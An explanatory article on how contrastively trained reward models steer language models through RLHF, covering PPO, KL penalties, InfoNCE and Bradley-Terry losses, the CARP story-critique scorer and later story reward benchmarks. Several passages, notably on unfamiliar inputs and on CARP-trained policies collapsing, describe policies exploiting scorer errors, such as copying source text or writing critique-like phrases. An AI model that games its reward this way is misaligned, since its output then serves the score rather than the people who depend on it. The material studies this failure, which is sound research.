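# Contrastively trained reward models for language models and their reliability on unfamiliar inputs

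## How a learned score steers a language model

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far, and therefore to every possible response to a prompt. Developers first train it to predict a very large collection of documents. The trained model writes fluently, but the most likely continuation of a question is often not a helpful answer, and nobody has a formula for "helpful" or "well told" that a computer could optimise directly. Developers therefore often train a second network, called a reward model or scorer, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number as a score. They then train the language model further so that its responses score higher.

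When the scorer learns from human judgments, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats it as one of several training stages. A newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, covers tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Learned scorers matter most where no such check exists, as with style, tone or story quality.

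Many scorers learn by contrast. Developers show the network a response that fits and one or more that do not, and train it to score the fitting one higher, instead of giving it a numerical rating to match for each response. They do this partly for practical reasons. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early demonstration of the method at OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked people for absolute ratings and found that the raters struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. Comparisons were easier to collect and, on synthetic tasks, almost as useful.

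A reward model learns from a limited set of texts, but the language model it is used to train produces new texts that no one has judged. If the reward model's scores stop tracking quality on those texts, more training makes the language model worse.

### Sampling, scoring, updating

Researchers call the language model in this setting the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The training loop is short:

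1. Take a prompt and let the policy write a response, drawing each piece of text at random according to the policy's own probabilities.
2. Give the prompt and response to the scorer and record the number.
3. Adjust the policy's parameters so that responses with good numbers become likelier and responses with bad numbers become rarer.
4. Repeat with new prompts. Ziegler and colleagues did this for two million responses.

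The loop works by trial and error because text is made of discrete tokens. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*, this means the gradient of the score can't be passed back through the text to the policy. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only the score of a finished sample and the probability the policy gave it.

The usual algorithm for the update has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A separate network, the value function, predicts the score the policy typically gets on a prompt, and PPO first compares each response's score with that prediction. If the prediction was 0.4 and the response scored 1.1, the response did 0.7 better than expected, so PPO raises the probability of the words in it. If a response scores below the prediction, PPO lowers the probability of its words.

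PPO then limits how far one round of updates can go. For each word, it divides the new probability by the probability at the time of sampling and clips this ratio to a narrow band around 1. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) says that clipping "removes the incentive" for moving the ratio outside the band. With a band of 20 per cent either way, if a word had probability 0.10 when sampled, raising it above 0.12 brings no further credit. The updated policy then writes new responses for the next round.

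PPO takes a lot of compute because it needs constant fresh sampling and an extra network for the value function. Lambert's book also covers several newer algorithms that fit into the same training loop. One of them, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), replaces the value function with the average score of several responses to the same prompt.

### The penalty for moving away

Clipping restrains a single round and nothing more. A probability that grows by a fifth each round is more than a thousand times larger after forty rounds. So RLHF adds a second restraint that refers back to the starting model. Write π for the policy, π₀ for the model it started from, x for the prompt, y for the response and r for the scorer's number. The reward that PPO actually works with is

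r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

The subtracted part is the KL penalty. If training has made a response 100 times more likely than it was at the start, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of 100, which is about 4.6. Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 for summarising news articles, which gives a penalty of 0.46. They had rescaled their scorer so that the starting model's responses had scores with mean 0 and variance 1, so this penalty is about half a standard deviation.

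Averaged over the policy's responses, the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training therefore aims to maximise

expected r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's output varied. It preserves coherence and relevance, which their labellers were not judging in the style tasks. It also keeps the output close to the kind of text on which the scores are valid, and this reason matters most for reliability.

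This objective has an exact solution, and a short argument gives it. At the best possible policy, moving a sliver of probability from one response to another cannot bring any gain. That can only hold if r − β log(π/π₀) has the same value for every response to a given prompt. Solving for π gives

best π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response keeps its starting probability, multiplied by exp(reward/β). Take a prompt with two possible responses, with starting probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and let the rarer one score one point higher. At β = 0.5 its odds grow by a factor of e², about 7.4, and its probability rises to 0.45. At β = 5 it barely moves, to 0.12. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, describes the two limits: with very large β the policy stays where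 it started, and with β near zero it collapses onto the highest-scoring responses that the starting model could produce at all.

The formula gives the optimal policy, but a training run may stop before reaching it. Ziegler and colleagues tested this with a reward they knew exactly, using a classifier that separates positive from negative reviews. After two million samples, PPO was still well below the estimated optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap.

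In "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences", summarising models trained on 60,000 human labels learned to copy from the source, although no copying mechanism had been built in. The starting model opened its summary with the first three words of the source for 1.3 per cent of Reddit posts and 10.4 per cent of news articles. After training, the figures were 28.3 and 77.6 per cent. The starting model occasionally copied, and its copied summaries tended to be accurate. Labellers were told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, so copied summaries tended to score well, and training multiplied their probability. The summaries did become more truthful (26 of 30 Reddit summaries held up on checking, against 6 of 30 before). But people also preferred them to the human-written reference summaries 96 per cent of the time on Reddit, which the researchers took as a sign that labellers were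 checking for something easier than quality. A reward model that predicted the labels perfectly would have produced the same behaviour.

### Two contrastive losses

The scorer is trained to minimize a loss, a number that measures how badly the network did on an example. A contrastive loss depends only on how far the fitting item scores above or below the others, and it shrinks as the fitting item's lead grows. Most scorers used with language models are trained with one of two such losses.

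Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced the InfoNCE loss for learning from unlabelled speech, images and text. The network sees a context, one item that truly belongs with it, and several negatives, items drawn from elsewhere. It gives each candidate a score s, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities of being the true match:

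loss = −log[ exp(s_match/τ) / sum over all candidates of exp(s/τ) ]

The similarities are often divided by a temperature τ, which sets how much differences between them matter. Suppose the match has similarity 0.8 to the context and two negatives have 0.3 and 0.1. At τ = 0.1 the three exponentials are about 2,981, 20 and 2.7, so the match gets probability 0.99. The loss is below 0.01, and the network has almost nothing left to learn from this example. At τ = 1 the exponentials are 2.23, 1.35 and 1.11, so the match gets only 0.48. The loss is 0.74, not far below the 1.10 that equal probabilities would give, and training would keep pushing the similarities apart.

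The Bradley-Terry loss comes from a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. Here the data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person or a model preferred. The loss is

loss = −log σ( s_preferred − s_rejected ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5, the probability that the preferred response wins is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. The size of the gradient on each score is one minus this probability, so it is more than four times as large for the swapped pair.

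Bradley-Terry is InfoNCE with two candidates. Start from the softmax with τ = 1 and divide top and bottom by the exponential of the preferred score:

exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂))) = σ(s₁ − s₂)

*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) uses the same step to connect methods that learn from pairs with methods that learn from many candidates. Ziegler and colleagues had already trained on an intermediate case, in which labellers picked the best of four continuations and the loss was a softmax over the four scores.

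InfoNCE and Bradley-Terry losses share the same algebra, but in practice they differ in where their negatives come from. An InfoNCE negative is usually a random item from another context, while a Bradley-Terry negative is an answer to the same prompt that somebody judged worse. This difference determines what the scorer has to detect. It may need to do little more than match the topic to tell a summary of the right article from a summary of another, but it cannot rely on topic to tell a good summary from a mediocre one of the same article.

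### A ranking without a zero

Adding 10 to both scores in the Bradley-Terry example gives 12.0 and 10.5. The difference is still 1.5, so the probability and the loss don't change. The amount added can differ from prompt to prompt. More comparison data can't determine this amount, because every comparison is between two responses to the same prompt and the shift cancels. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, describe this as an identification problem, because pairwise data determine only differences in reward.

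InfoNCE has the same gap. Van den Oord and colleagues showed that the ideal score reflects how many times more likely the item is with this context than in general, but only up to a constant factor. Multiplying that ratio by a constant adds a constant to the score. Similarities limited to the range −1 to 1 can shift less, but adding 0.05 to all three in the example above still changes nothing. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) concludes that the learned ratio cannot be used in a formula that needs its true value.

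A high score therefore means that a response is better than the alternatives for the same prompt. No particular score marks a response as acceptable, and a response that scores 3.0 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than one that scores 1.0 on another.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so in theory such a shift does no harm in the reinforcement-learning loop. In the formula for the optimum, the extra factor multiplies every response's probability equally and is absorbed into Z(x). Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses this cancellation to train the policy on ranked pairs without a separate scorer. It treats β · log(π/π₀) as the score and minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on it. This works because the one unknown term, β · log Z(x), is the same for both responses and drops out.

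Because the scores have no fixed zero, they don't show whether a response is good enough to use. This problem is clearest in Best-of-N, which samples N responses and keeps the one the scorer rates highest, without training the policy. If all N are bad, it returns the least bad. Rho and Lee (2025) found in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* that the number of unacceptable responses passed as acceptable more than doubled as N went from 1 to 32.

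Rho and Lee propose letting annotators reject every candidate. The softmax treats rejection as one more candidate with its score fixed at zero, so a positive score means an annotator would be more likely to accept the response than reject it. Using zero as the threshold for withholding a response cut false acceptances by 70 per cent in a test on film-review sentiment. The test covers only one narrow setting, and the method requires data that most preference datasets lack. One public dataset they mention, HelpSteer2-Preference, did have a label for "neither response is valid", but its creators used it to discard those examples.

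### Unfamiliar inputs

An input is out of distribution when it is unlike the scorer's training data. This can happen in three ways.

A scorer trained on requests for summaries may be used on a new kind of prompt, such as a request for legal advice. The responses can be ordinary legal advice, but the scorer's training data included no responses of that kind.

A response to a familiar prompt can have an unusual form, such as a paraphrase, a strange layout, an abrupt change of language, or great length. Zhao gives the example of a scorer trained on pairs where the shorter answer usually left out something important. Length predicts preference quite well in that training data, so the scorer also gives a high score to a long answer that contains no extra information.

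Training a policy against a reward model changes the mix of responses that the reward model has to score. The prompts are familiar, and each response may look normal on its own, but training has made high-scoring responses more common. Researchers can use a fixed test set to check how the reward model handles new prompts or odd wording before training starts. They cannot test for this shift in the same way, because these responses do not exist in any quantity until the policy has trained against that particular reward model.

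A scorer's mistakes have no effect on which responses appear in a fixed test set. When a policy is trained to maximize the score, however, its output becomes concentrated on responses that the scorer rates too highly.

A scoring error can make a rare response dominate a policy's output. Suppose that, for some prompt, one response has a starting probability of 0.001, and the scorer wrongly rates it 5 points above all the others, which it rates equally. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies that response's weight relative to the others by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The response then has a weight of 22 against 0.999 for everything else, so it makes up about 96 per cent of the policy's output. Its share would be 13 per cent at β = 1 and about 1 per cent at β = 2. The arithmetic is the same in the more realistic case of a family of responses that share some quirk and have a combined probability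 of 0.001.

If the scorer instead rates a good response 5 points too low, the optimal policy almost never produces it. Little is lost, because that response made up only a thousandth of the output to begin with. A rare overestimate can therefore do more harm than a rare underestimate, since the policy may come to produce mostly the overrated response.

Ordinary testing would barely detect the fault. The usual check on a scorer is preference accuracy, the share of ranked pairs it orders as the labels do. If the pairs come from the starting model, a response with probability 0.001 appears in about 0.2 per cent of pairs for that prompt. A scorer that misordered all of these pairs would lose at most 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. Best-of-N offers some protection because it can only choose among responses that the starting model generates. The mis-scored response appears in 1.6 per cent of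 batches with N = 16 and about 9.5 per cent with N = 100.

The effect of an overestimate depends only on the ratio of the error to β. An error of five points would be implausibly large on a scorer scaled to unit variance, but at the β = 0.1 that Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, an overestimate of one point produces the same 96 per cent. The KL penalty would not necessarily look alarming on a training chart either. The optimal policy in the example lies about 6.4 nats from the starting model (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), and Ziegler and colleagues deliberately aimed for 6 nats in one of their style tasks and 10 in the other. In practice, PPO must happen to sample the response before it can amplify it, and a run can stop well short of the optimum. How quickly real scorers go wrong under this pressure has to be measured.

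Ziegler and colleagues foresaw the problem and tried to address it by collecting human labels throughout policy training. In their "online" runs, they retrained the scorer 19 times, each time including new labels on the policy's latest responses. In "offline" runs, the scorer learned only from the starting model's responses. With 60,000 labels each, people preferred the online model's summaries to the offline model's 64 per cent of the time on Reddit posts (the paper's introduction gives 71) and 65 per cent on news articles. The two models performed about equally well at continuing a story in a cheerful or a descriptive style.

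The contrast between the tasks is suggestive, but it rests on few training runs, and the researchers warned that runs varied a good deal. Style needed only about 5,000 comparisons and may simply be easier to score. The online runs were also hard to operate because a bug in any part stopped everything, and bad labels were often discovered only after the scorer had learned from them. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches instead. In each batch, researchers train the scorer, freeze it, train the policy against it, and only then collect labels on what the new policy writes. The scorer therefore still doesn't update as the policy changes within a batch.

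## CARP: scoring stories by matching them with critiques

*Cut the CARP* (Matiana, Smith and colleagues, 2021) trains a scorer on comments that readers had already written about unpublished stories, so nobody has to rate or rank any stories. Ziegler and colleagues, by contrast, had to collect new human comparisons for every task. The scorer, CARP (Contrastive Authoring and Reviewing Pairing), learns which critique belongs with which passage. A user can then write a critique, such as "This is too cheery", and CARP returns a number for how well it fits a given story.

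### CLIP, the model for CARP

The method comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They first trained a network to predict the words of each caption. When they changed the task to picking the right caption out of a batch, the network learned to recognise objects about four times as efficiently.

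Each CLIP training step takes N images and their N captions. One encoder (a network that turns its input into a vector) processes the images and another processes the captions. CLIP computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. These values form an N × N table with the true pairs on the diagonal and negatives, or mismatched pairs, everywhere else. The InfoNCE loss trains the encoders to match each image to its caption across the rows and each caption to its image down the columns. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so every image came with 32,767 wrong captions without extra labelling.

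To classify a photo with CLIP, a user writes one caption per category ("A photo of a boxer, a type of pet") and picks the caption that CLIP scores as most similar to the photo. Researchers call this zero-shot use because it needs no labelled examples of the task. CLIP reached 76.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million training images.

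CLIP did much worse on handwritten digits, classifying 88 per cent correctly. A simple linear classifier working on raw pixels did better. A search of CLIP's training data found almost no images similar to the digits. Radford and colleagues concluded that CLIP does little to fix the poor generalisation of deep networks. It relies on its training set being broad enough that few inputs are unfamiliar, which they called a naive assumption. CARP was trained on about 300 times fewer pairs than CLIP.

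### Passages and critiques

The Story-Critique dataset contains 1,378,696 critiques of more than 80,000 stories. Each critique refers to a particular passage, so the researchers could extract that passage and pair it with the critique. The sites that hosted the stories asked to remain anonymous, and they decide whether anyone else gets the data.

A scorer could match many of the raw pairs without learning anything about stories. If a critique quotes "the lantern swung over the black water", a simple text search finds the passage. Matiana and colleagues therefore looked for the longest sequence of words that each critique shared with its passage, and replaced it with a placeholder if it had at least four words. Names cause the same problem, since a critique that mentions Marguerite probably belongs to a passage that does too. The researchers replaced names with generic numbered ones, which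 also protected the authors' privacy. A manual check of 200 replacements found no missed names. The team also dropped about 75,000 pairs in which either text had fewer than eight characters, which removed comments like "lol".

Masking can't remove every shortcut. The model can still pair a critique that mentions a dragon with a passage that has a dragon in it, so matching by topic remains fairly effective.

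The critiques are mostly about faults. A sentiment classifier labelled 32 per cent of them positive, against 67 per cent of the replies in WritingPrompts, a dataset of stories from Reddit. Negative critiques were on average twice as long as positive ones. CARP therefore had much more detailed training material on a passage's faults than on its strengths. To detect a passage without major problems, the researchers suggested using a smiley face as the critique, since editors often left one when they liked something.

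### From two texts to one number

CARP computes its score in five steps:

1. It cuts or pads the passage and the critique to 512 tokens each.
2. Two separate copies of RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words, read the two texts. One reads only passages and the other only critiques. Each produces a vector for every token.
3. CARP adds up the token vectors of each text, leaving out the padding, and normalises the sum.
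4. A final layer projects each sum to a vector of 2,048 numbers.
5. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors.

During training, CARP multiplies the similarities by a learned number, which corresponds to 1/τ in the InfoNCE formula. Matiana and colleagues limited its range to keep training stable. They used batches of 2,048 pairs, so each passage had one correct critique and 2,047 wrong ones. To fit such batches in memory, they first computed all the vectors without tracking gradients, then encoded the batch again in slices and added up the gradients.

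CARP encodes the passage and the critique separately, compressing the passage into 2,048 numbers without using the critique. This reduces the computation needed for scoring, because a user can encode a critique once and compare it with thousands of stories. But the comparison uses only the encoded numbers, so CARP can't check a particular point in the critique against the passage's text, as a network that processes both texts together could.

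### A critique as a criterion

To score stories with CARP, a user writes a critique that a story with the desired property would attract, such as "This is really depressing" for a gloomy story. CARP encodes this critique as it would any critique in the dataset, then scores each story by its similarity to the critique.

Because CARP learns with the InfoNCE loss, its score at best reflects how much more likely an editor would be to write the critique about this passage than about a random one. It doesn't directly measure whether the story is depressing, and editors' habits affect it. Matiana and colleagues found that an ellipsis could be used to detect grammatical and wording errors, because editors often began such corrections with one. "Show, don't tell" worked for passages with too little action, but they advised using it sparingly because the remark often depends on the rest of the story.

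The exact wording matters for the same reason. "This is boring" and "I lost interest here" express nearly the same judgement, but different editors may use them about different kinds of passage. Matiana and colleagues used Pegasus, another language model, to paraphrase each criterion four ways and averaged the similarities. If each wording adds an independent error of the same size, the average of four has half the error of one, but averaging can't remove an error that all four share. Averaging over 80 caption templates similarly raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over a single template.

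### Finding the right critique among a thousand

Matiana and colleagues trained three sizes of CARP for 1,400 steps and tested them on 1,000 held-out pairs.

| Model | Parameters | Validation loss | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARP-Tiny | 58 million | 5.06 | 0.142 |
| CARP-Base | 252 million | 4.76 | 0.148 |
| CARP-Large | 715 million | 4.51 | 0.176 |

How good CARP-Large's accuracy of 0.176 is depends on the number of candidate critiques, which the paper doesn't state. A scorer that gave K candidates equal probability would have a loss of ln K, so CARP-Tiny's loss of 5.06 would match equal guessing among about 158 candidates. CARP-Tiny was clearly doing better than equal guessing, so it probably faced many more than 158, presumably all 1,000. If so, equal guessing would have a loss of 6.91 and be right 0.1 per cent of the time, and CARP-Large found the right critique 176 times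 as often as chance.

CARP still missed the correct match more than four times in five, although some of those misses were unavoidable. A critique such as "I think you can cut this" could belong to hundreds of passages, and even an expert editor could not say which one it was written about. Matiana and colleagues also trained a text generator on the dataset, and four of the seven sample critiques they printed suggest cutting something.

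The test also shows little about unfamiliar stories. The average story in the dataset has about 17 critiques, and the dataset doesn't record which story a passage came from. If the researchers drew the 1,000 pairs at random, most of them came from stories that were partly in CARP's training data.

### Two hundred readers and seven stories

To test CARP against human judgement, Matiana et al. recruited 200 college-educated native English speakers. Colleagues unfamiliar with CARP supplied seven short stories. Each participant read three and chose the reviews that fitted from a list of nine, which included "This kind of drags on", "This ending feels abrupt" and "Could use more visual imagery". Each story had about 86 readers, who picked 3.2 reviews on average.

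The baselines all used GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, more than eight times as many as CARP-Large. The researchers fine-tuned one version on the passage-critique pairs, prompted another with two example critiques, and prompted a third with a multiple-choice quiz. A review's score was the probability GPT-J gave its text, adjusted for length.

CARP's scores came closer to the readers' choices than GPT-J's did, and larger versions of CARP did better than smaller ones. The cosine similarity between CARP-Large's distribution over the nine reviews and the readers' distribution reached 0.9 in some cases. The fine-tuned GPT-J did worst of the baselines, even though it had learned from the same dataset as CARP. This suggests that the contrastive objective contributed to CARP's advantage.

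The way the researchers compared the distributions makes the size of the advantage hard to judge. They counted the votes for each review, subtracted the lowest count and applied a softmax. If they used raw counts, as their description suggests, a review with five more votes than another gets 148 times its weight. The most popular of the nine reviews then gets almost all the weight in the readers' distribution. A softmax also depends on the scale of its inputs, and GPT-J's log-probabilities are on a different scale from CARP's similarities. Some of the gap may therefore come from how sharply each model's distribution peaked, which a comparison of rankings would have avoided.

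With 86 readers per story, the study measured opinion about each of its seven stories well, but how far the result extends to other stories depends on the number of stories tested. If CARP and a baseline were equally good, CARP would have a 1 in 128 chance of winning on all seven, so doing so would be fair evidence of an advantage on stories of this kind. But seven stories are too few to find occasional failures. If CARP badly misjudged one story in ten, a random sample of seven would include no such story 48 per cent of the time.

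The stories were also much alike. The paper's appendix prints seven passages written by colleagues, probably the ones used in the study, each a few sentences long. At least four contain a plain contradiction. In one, a woman drives to the beach in her sports car and arrives on her motorcycle. None of the nine reviews mentions contradictions, so the study couldn't test whether CARP detects them, although the paper presents incoherence as a central problem of machine-written stories. The study also included no text from a language model, which is what CARP had to score when *Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues, 2022) used it as a reward.

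### Story scorers in 2025 and 2026

Recent story scorers mostly learn from ranked pairs of stories rather than from critiques. General-purpose preference reward models judge creative writing poorly. *Writing-Zero* (2025) tested two that had scored 94 and 95 per cent on RewardBench, a widely used general benchmark, and both scored about 56 per cent on this task. A reward model trained on writing scored 64.7 per cent.

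In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) built a larger training set from a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a shared prompt. In each pair, the story with more upvotes counts as the better one. Upvotes are a noisy label, so the researchers required at least 10 for each story and a gap of at least 25 per cent. They also kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later, so that it couldn't have won by being visible for longer. They then balanced the lengths, because the winner had been the longer story in 65 per cent of pairs. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing. Filtering mattered more than quantity, as small reward models trained on 395,000 or 1.03 million loosely filtered pairs levelled off at 65 to 70 per cent accuracy.

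The best reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss agreed with the upvotes on 78 per cent of test pairs. A language model fine-tuned to name the better story did about as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best of the prompted judges, with 73 per cent. These were general language models that were given both stories and asked to choose. Much stronger models have since superseded them, so the gap may have closed.

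When Fein and colleagues trained the fine-tuned judge to write out its reasoning first, its accuracy fell to 72 per cent. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found the opposite on another benchmark, where judges that reason reached 81.8 per cent and standard reward models 52.7. The labels may explain part of the difference. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), trained evaluators scored the texts in that benchmark for creativity, style and emotional resonance, and a judge can reason about those criteria more easily than it can predict what Reddit users will upvote.

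Fein and colleagues also tested their best reward model on five other sets of writing, which consist largely of edited drafts by language models.

| Test set | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| LitBench | 78% |
| Style-Mimic | 66.8% |
| LM Arena | 53.8% |
| Synthetic-Mirror | 50.2% |
| LAMP-Test | 47.8% |
| Art-or-Artifice | 47.2% |

In a separate experiment, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and people compared the story the reward model ranked first with the one it ranked last. They preferred the top-ranked story 56.4 per cent of the time. Fein and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model generalises to machine-written stories, but the evidence is weak because the first and last of 64 should be the easiest pair to tell apart. The stories may have differed little in quality, but the reward model would face much the same kind of choice when used to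 train a policy.

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models and other judges on human and machine writing together. Its benchmark, StoryRMB, has 1,133 sets of four stories, and a scorer has to pick the best story in each set, so chance is 25 per cent. GPT-4o, the best existing judge, got 66.3 per cent. Several reward models scored below chance, the lowest at 14.9 per cent. In 509 of the sets, the best story is by a human and the other three are by language models. A scorer that never chose the human story in those sets and guessed at random in the rest would get about 14 per cent, so a strong bias towards machine-written text could account for the lowest scores.

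The benchmark also rewards the opposite bias. Whenever a set includes a human story, that story is the right answer, because annotators only confirmed that it was the best and the researchers dropped the sets where they were unsure. A program that could recognise human writing, and guessed when a set had none, would score 59 per cent, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 56.8.

This complicates the result for StoryReward, the reward model that Xia and colleagues trained on about 100,000 pairs. Its better version reached 75.0 per cent. In about 30,000 of its training pairs, the preferred text is a human story and the rejected one is a version that a language model was used to make worse. The stories it selects also vary more in sentence length than the benchmark's winners, and the researchers suspect that it treats this trait of human writing as a sign of quality.

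Xia and colleagues had seen a worse shortcut in an earlier attempt, which used human stories as the preferred texts and ordinary machine-written ones as the rejected texts. That reward model scored under 30 per cent on StoryRMB. Recognising human writing would have given it a score of at least 45 per cent, so whatever cue it had learned didn't carry over even to the benchmark's human stories. They fixed this by having language models write both texts in such pairs, using the human version as a guide for only one of the texts.

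The best evidence that StoryReward detects more than human authorship comes from a Best-of-16 test in which Llama 3.1 70B wrote every story. Annotators ranked 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and Xia and colleagues compared the stories that different reward models selected. StoryReward's choice ranked above that of Skywork-Reward-27B, a general reward model, for 72 per cent of premises and below it for 25 per cent. Results against four other general reward models were similar, but the test included no prompted judges, which had been the stronger competitors on StoryRMB.

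## Training a story generator on CARP's score

A year after CARP appeared, Castricato and colleagues used its score as the reward in reinforcement learning, to train a language model to write stories with whatever property a user asks for, such as vivid imagery or a fight. Few labelled story collections exist for such properties, but CARP can score a story against any critique a user types. Training on this score worked for some properties and failed for others, so the researchers had to turn CARP into a much narrower scorer to get a dependable reward.

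### The training runs

The policy was a version of GPT-2 with 750 million parameters. Castricato and colleagues first fine-tuned it on ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday events, and held back 5 per cent of the collection as a source of prompts. They then trained a separate copy with PPO for each criterion:

1. Take the first five tokens of a held-out story.
2. Let the policy continue the story for up to 60 tokens.
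3. Compute CARP's similarity between the continuation and the text of the criterion, and use it as the reward.
4. Subtract a KL penalty at every token and update the policy.

Freezing all but the last two layers of the network gave the best results. A run of 20,000 steps took about an hour on one GPU.

The KL penalty was loose. In the one run whose settings the researchers published, β starts at 0.2 and the target KL divergence is 50 nats, compared with the 6 and 10 used by Ziegler and colleagues. At 50 nats, a typical continuation is about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely under the trained policy as under the starting model, or 2.3 times as likely per token over 60 tokens. The policy can therefore move far from ROCStories before the penalty holds it back, and CARP was not trained on even ROCStories.

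### Collapse, or no learning at all

In early experiments, Castricato and colleagues found that with some criteria the policy exploited CARP's score and collapsed, while with others it learned nothing. They don't report how often each failure happened.

They attribute the problem to CARP giving many continuations middling scores, which makes it hard for PPO to tell better ones from worse ones. The formula for the optimal policy shows how this could prevent learning. Suppose two continuations have similarities of 0.35 and 0.30 to the criterion. If the reward is the plain cosine similarity and β is 0.2, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better continuation over the worse one by exp(0.05/0.2), or only about 1.28.

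The collapse requires some kind of text to score much higher than it should, so bunched scores don't explain it. Castricato and colleagues suggest that CARP is much more sensitive to some criteria than to others. If so, a penalty that stops all learning on one criterion could be too weak on another.

The sample stories contain some likely signs of exploitation. Of the ten printed stories from the policy trained with plain CARP towards "good", meaning a morally good main character, five involve a homeless man or a homeless shelter. Of the five stories for "evil", three use the word itself, and one begins "This story was about an evil clown," which sounds like a reader's comment about a story. CARP scores a passage by its similarity to a critique, so text that resembles a critique may score well even if nobody in it does anything evil.

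### Six classes in place of a free critique

Castricato and colleagues repaired the reward by replacing the typed critique with a small set of fixed classes. They called the new scorer CARP CoOp, after Context Optimization, a method for tuning the captions that CLIP uses as class labels. They built it in eight steps:

1. Encode critiques from the Story-Critique dataset as vectors with CARP.
2. Project the vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbouring points together. Two dimensions left the fewest critiques outside any cluster.
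3. Look for dense groups with a clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN. It found 91 clusters and set aside about half of the critiques as noise.
4. Read a few critiques from each cluster and name the story feature they share. Drop the unclear clusters and merge duplicates, such as two that were both about humour.
5. Average the original, unprojected vectors in each cluster to get its centre, and keep six well-separated classes: family, music, accidents, religion, imagery and fighting.
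6. Label each passage with the class whose centre is most similar to its critique. Discard passages whose critiques aren't close enough to any centre, and take 1,000 passages per class.
7. Starting from the trained CARP, train the scorer to predict a passage's class. For each class it learns a soft prompt, a series of vectors that takes the place of a written critique. The classes share all of these vectors except one.
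8. Use the logarithm of the probability that the scorer gives the desired class as the reward.

The classes need equal numbers of examples. When they were unbalanced, the scorer overfitted to the common classes and gave only a weak signal for the rest.

The new reward separates continuations much more sharply. If the scorer assigns equal probability to all six classes, the desired class has a probability of 1/6 and the reward is −1.79. If it assigns the desired class a probability of 0.9, the reward is −0.11. At β = 0.2, that difference multiplies the second continuation's weight relative to the first by about 4,600.

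The logarithm also limits the incentive to exaggerate, since raising the probability from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only 0.10 to the reward. The six probabilities add up to 1, so making a continuation more similar to every class at once doesn't increase the reward.

The drawback is that users can no longer type their own critique, which was much of CARP's appeal as a reward. They have to pick one of the trained classes or supply examples for a new one.

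The clusters also suggest what CARP had learned. Some concern the writing, such as info-dumps, abrupt transitions and confusing dialogue, while others are subjects, such as horses, trains, drinks, and dogs and cats. Of the six classes the researchers kept, only imagery is about how a story is written. CARP could often match critiques to passages by topic, so it isn't surprising that the clearest classes in its vectors are mostly topics.

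### Good, neutral and evil characters

The critiques in CARP's training data don't discuss whether characters behave morally. To score stories on this, Castricato and colleagues used Moral Stories, a dataset of 12,000 short narratives that each contain a moral and an immoral action with their consequences. They gave GPT-J examples from it and had the model write new story segments, then label the main character as good, neutral or evil. This produced 17,157 labelled segments, and about 1,000 per label were enough to train a second scorer, Alignment CARP CoOp. All the labels came from GPT-J, so the scorer learned to classify characters the way GPT-J does.

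### Twenty-five readers

To evaluate the stories, Castricato and colleagues recruited 25 people to read 44 segments each. For each segment, readers chose the best label from either the six topics or the three kinds of character. The researchers counted how often readers picked the intended label.

The experiment compared four kinds of generator. Two were GPT-2 policies, one trained with plain CARP and the other with CARP CoOp. The third used GeDi, in which a second model shifts the generator's word probabilities towards a topic. The fourth was GPT-NeoX-20B, which is more than 20 times as large as GPT-2. It was prompted with the criterion and an opening sentence.

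| Generator | Topic recognised | Character type recognised |
|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 37.1% | 56.1% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 48.9% | 46.0% |
| GPT-2 with plain CARP | 53.3% | 50.6% |
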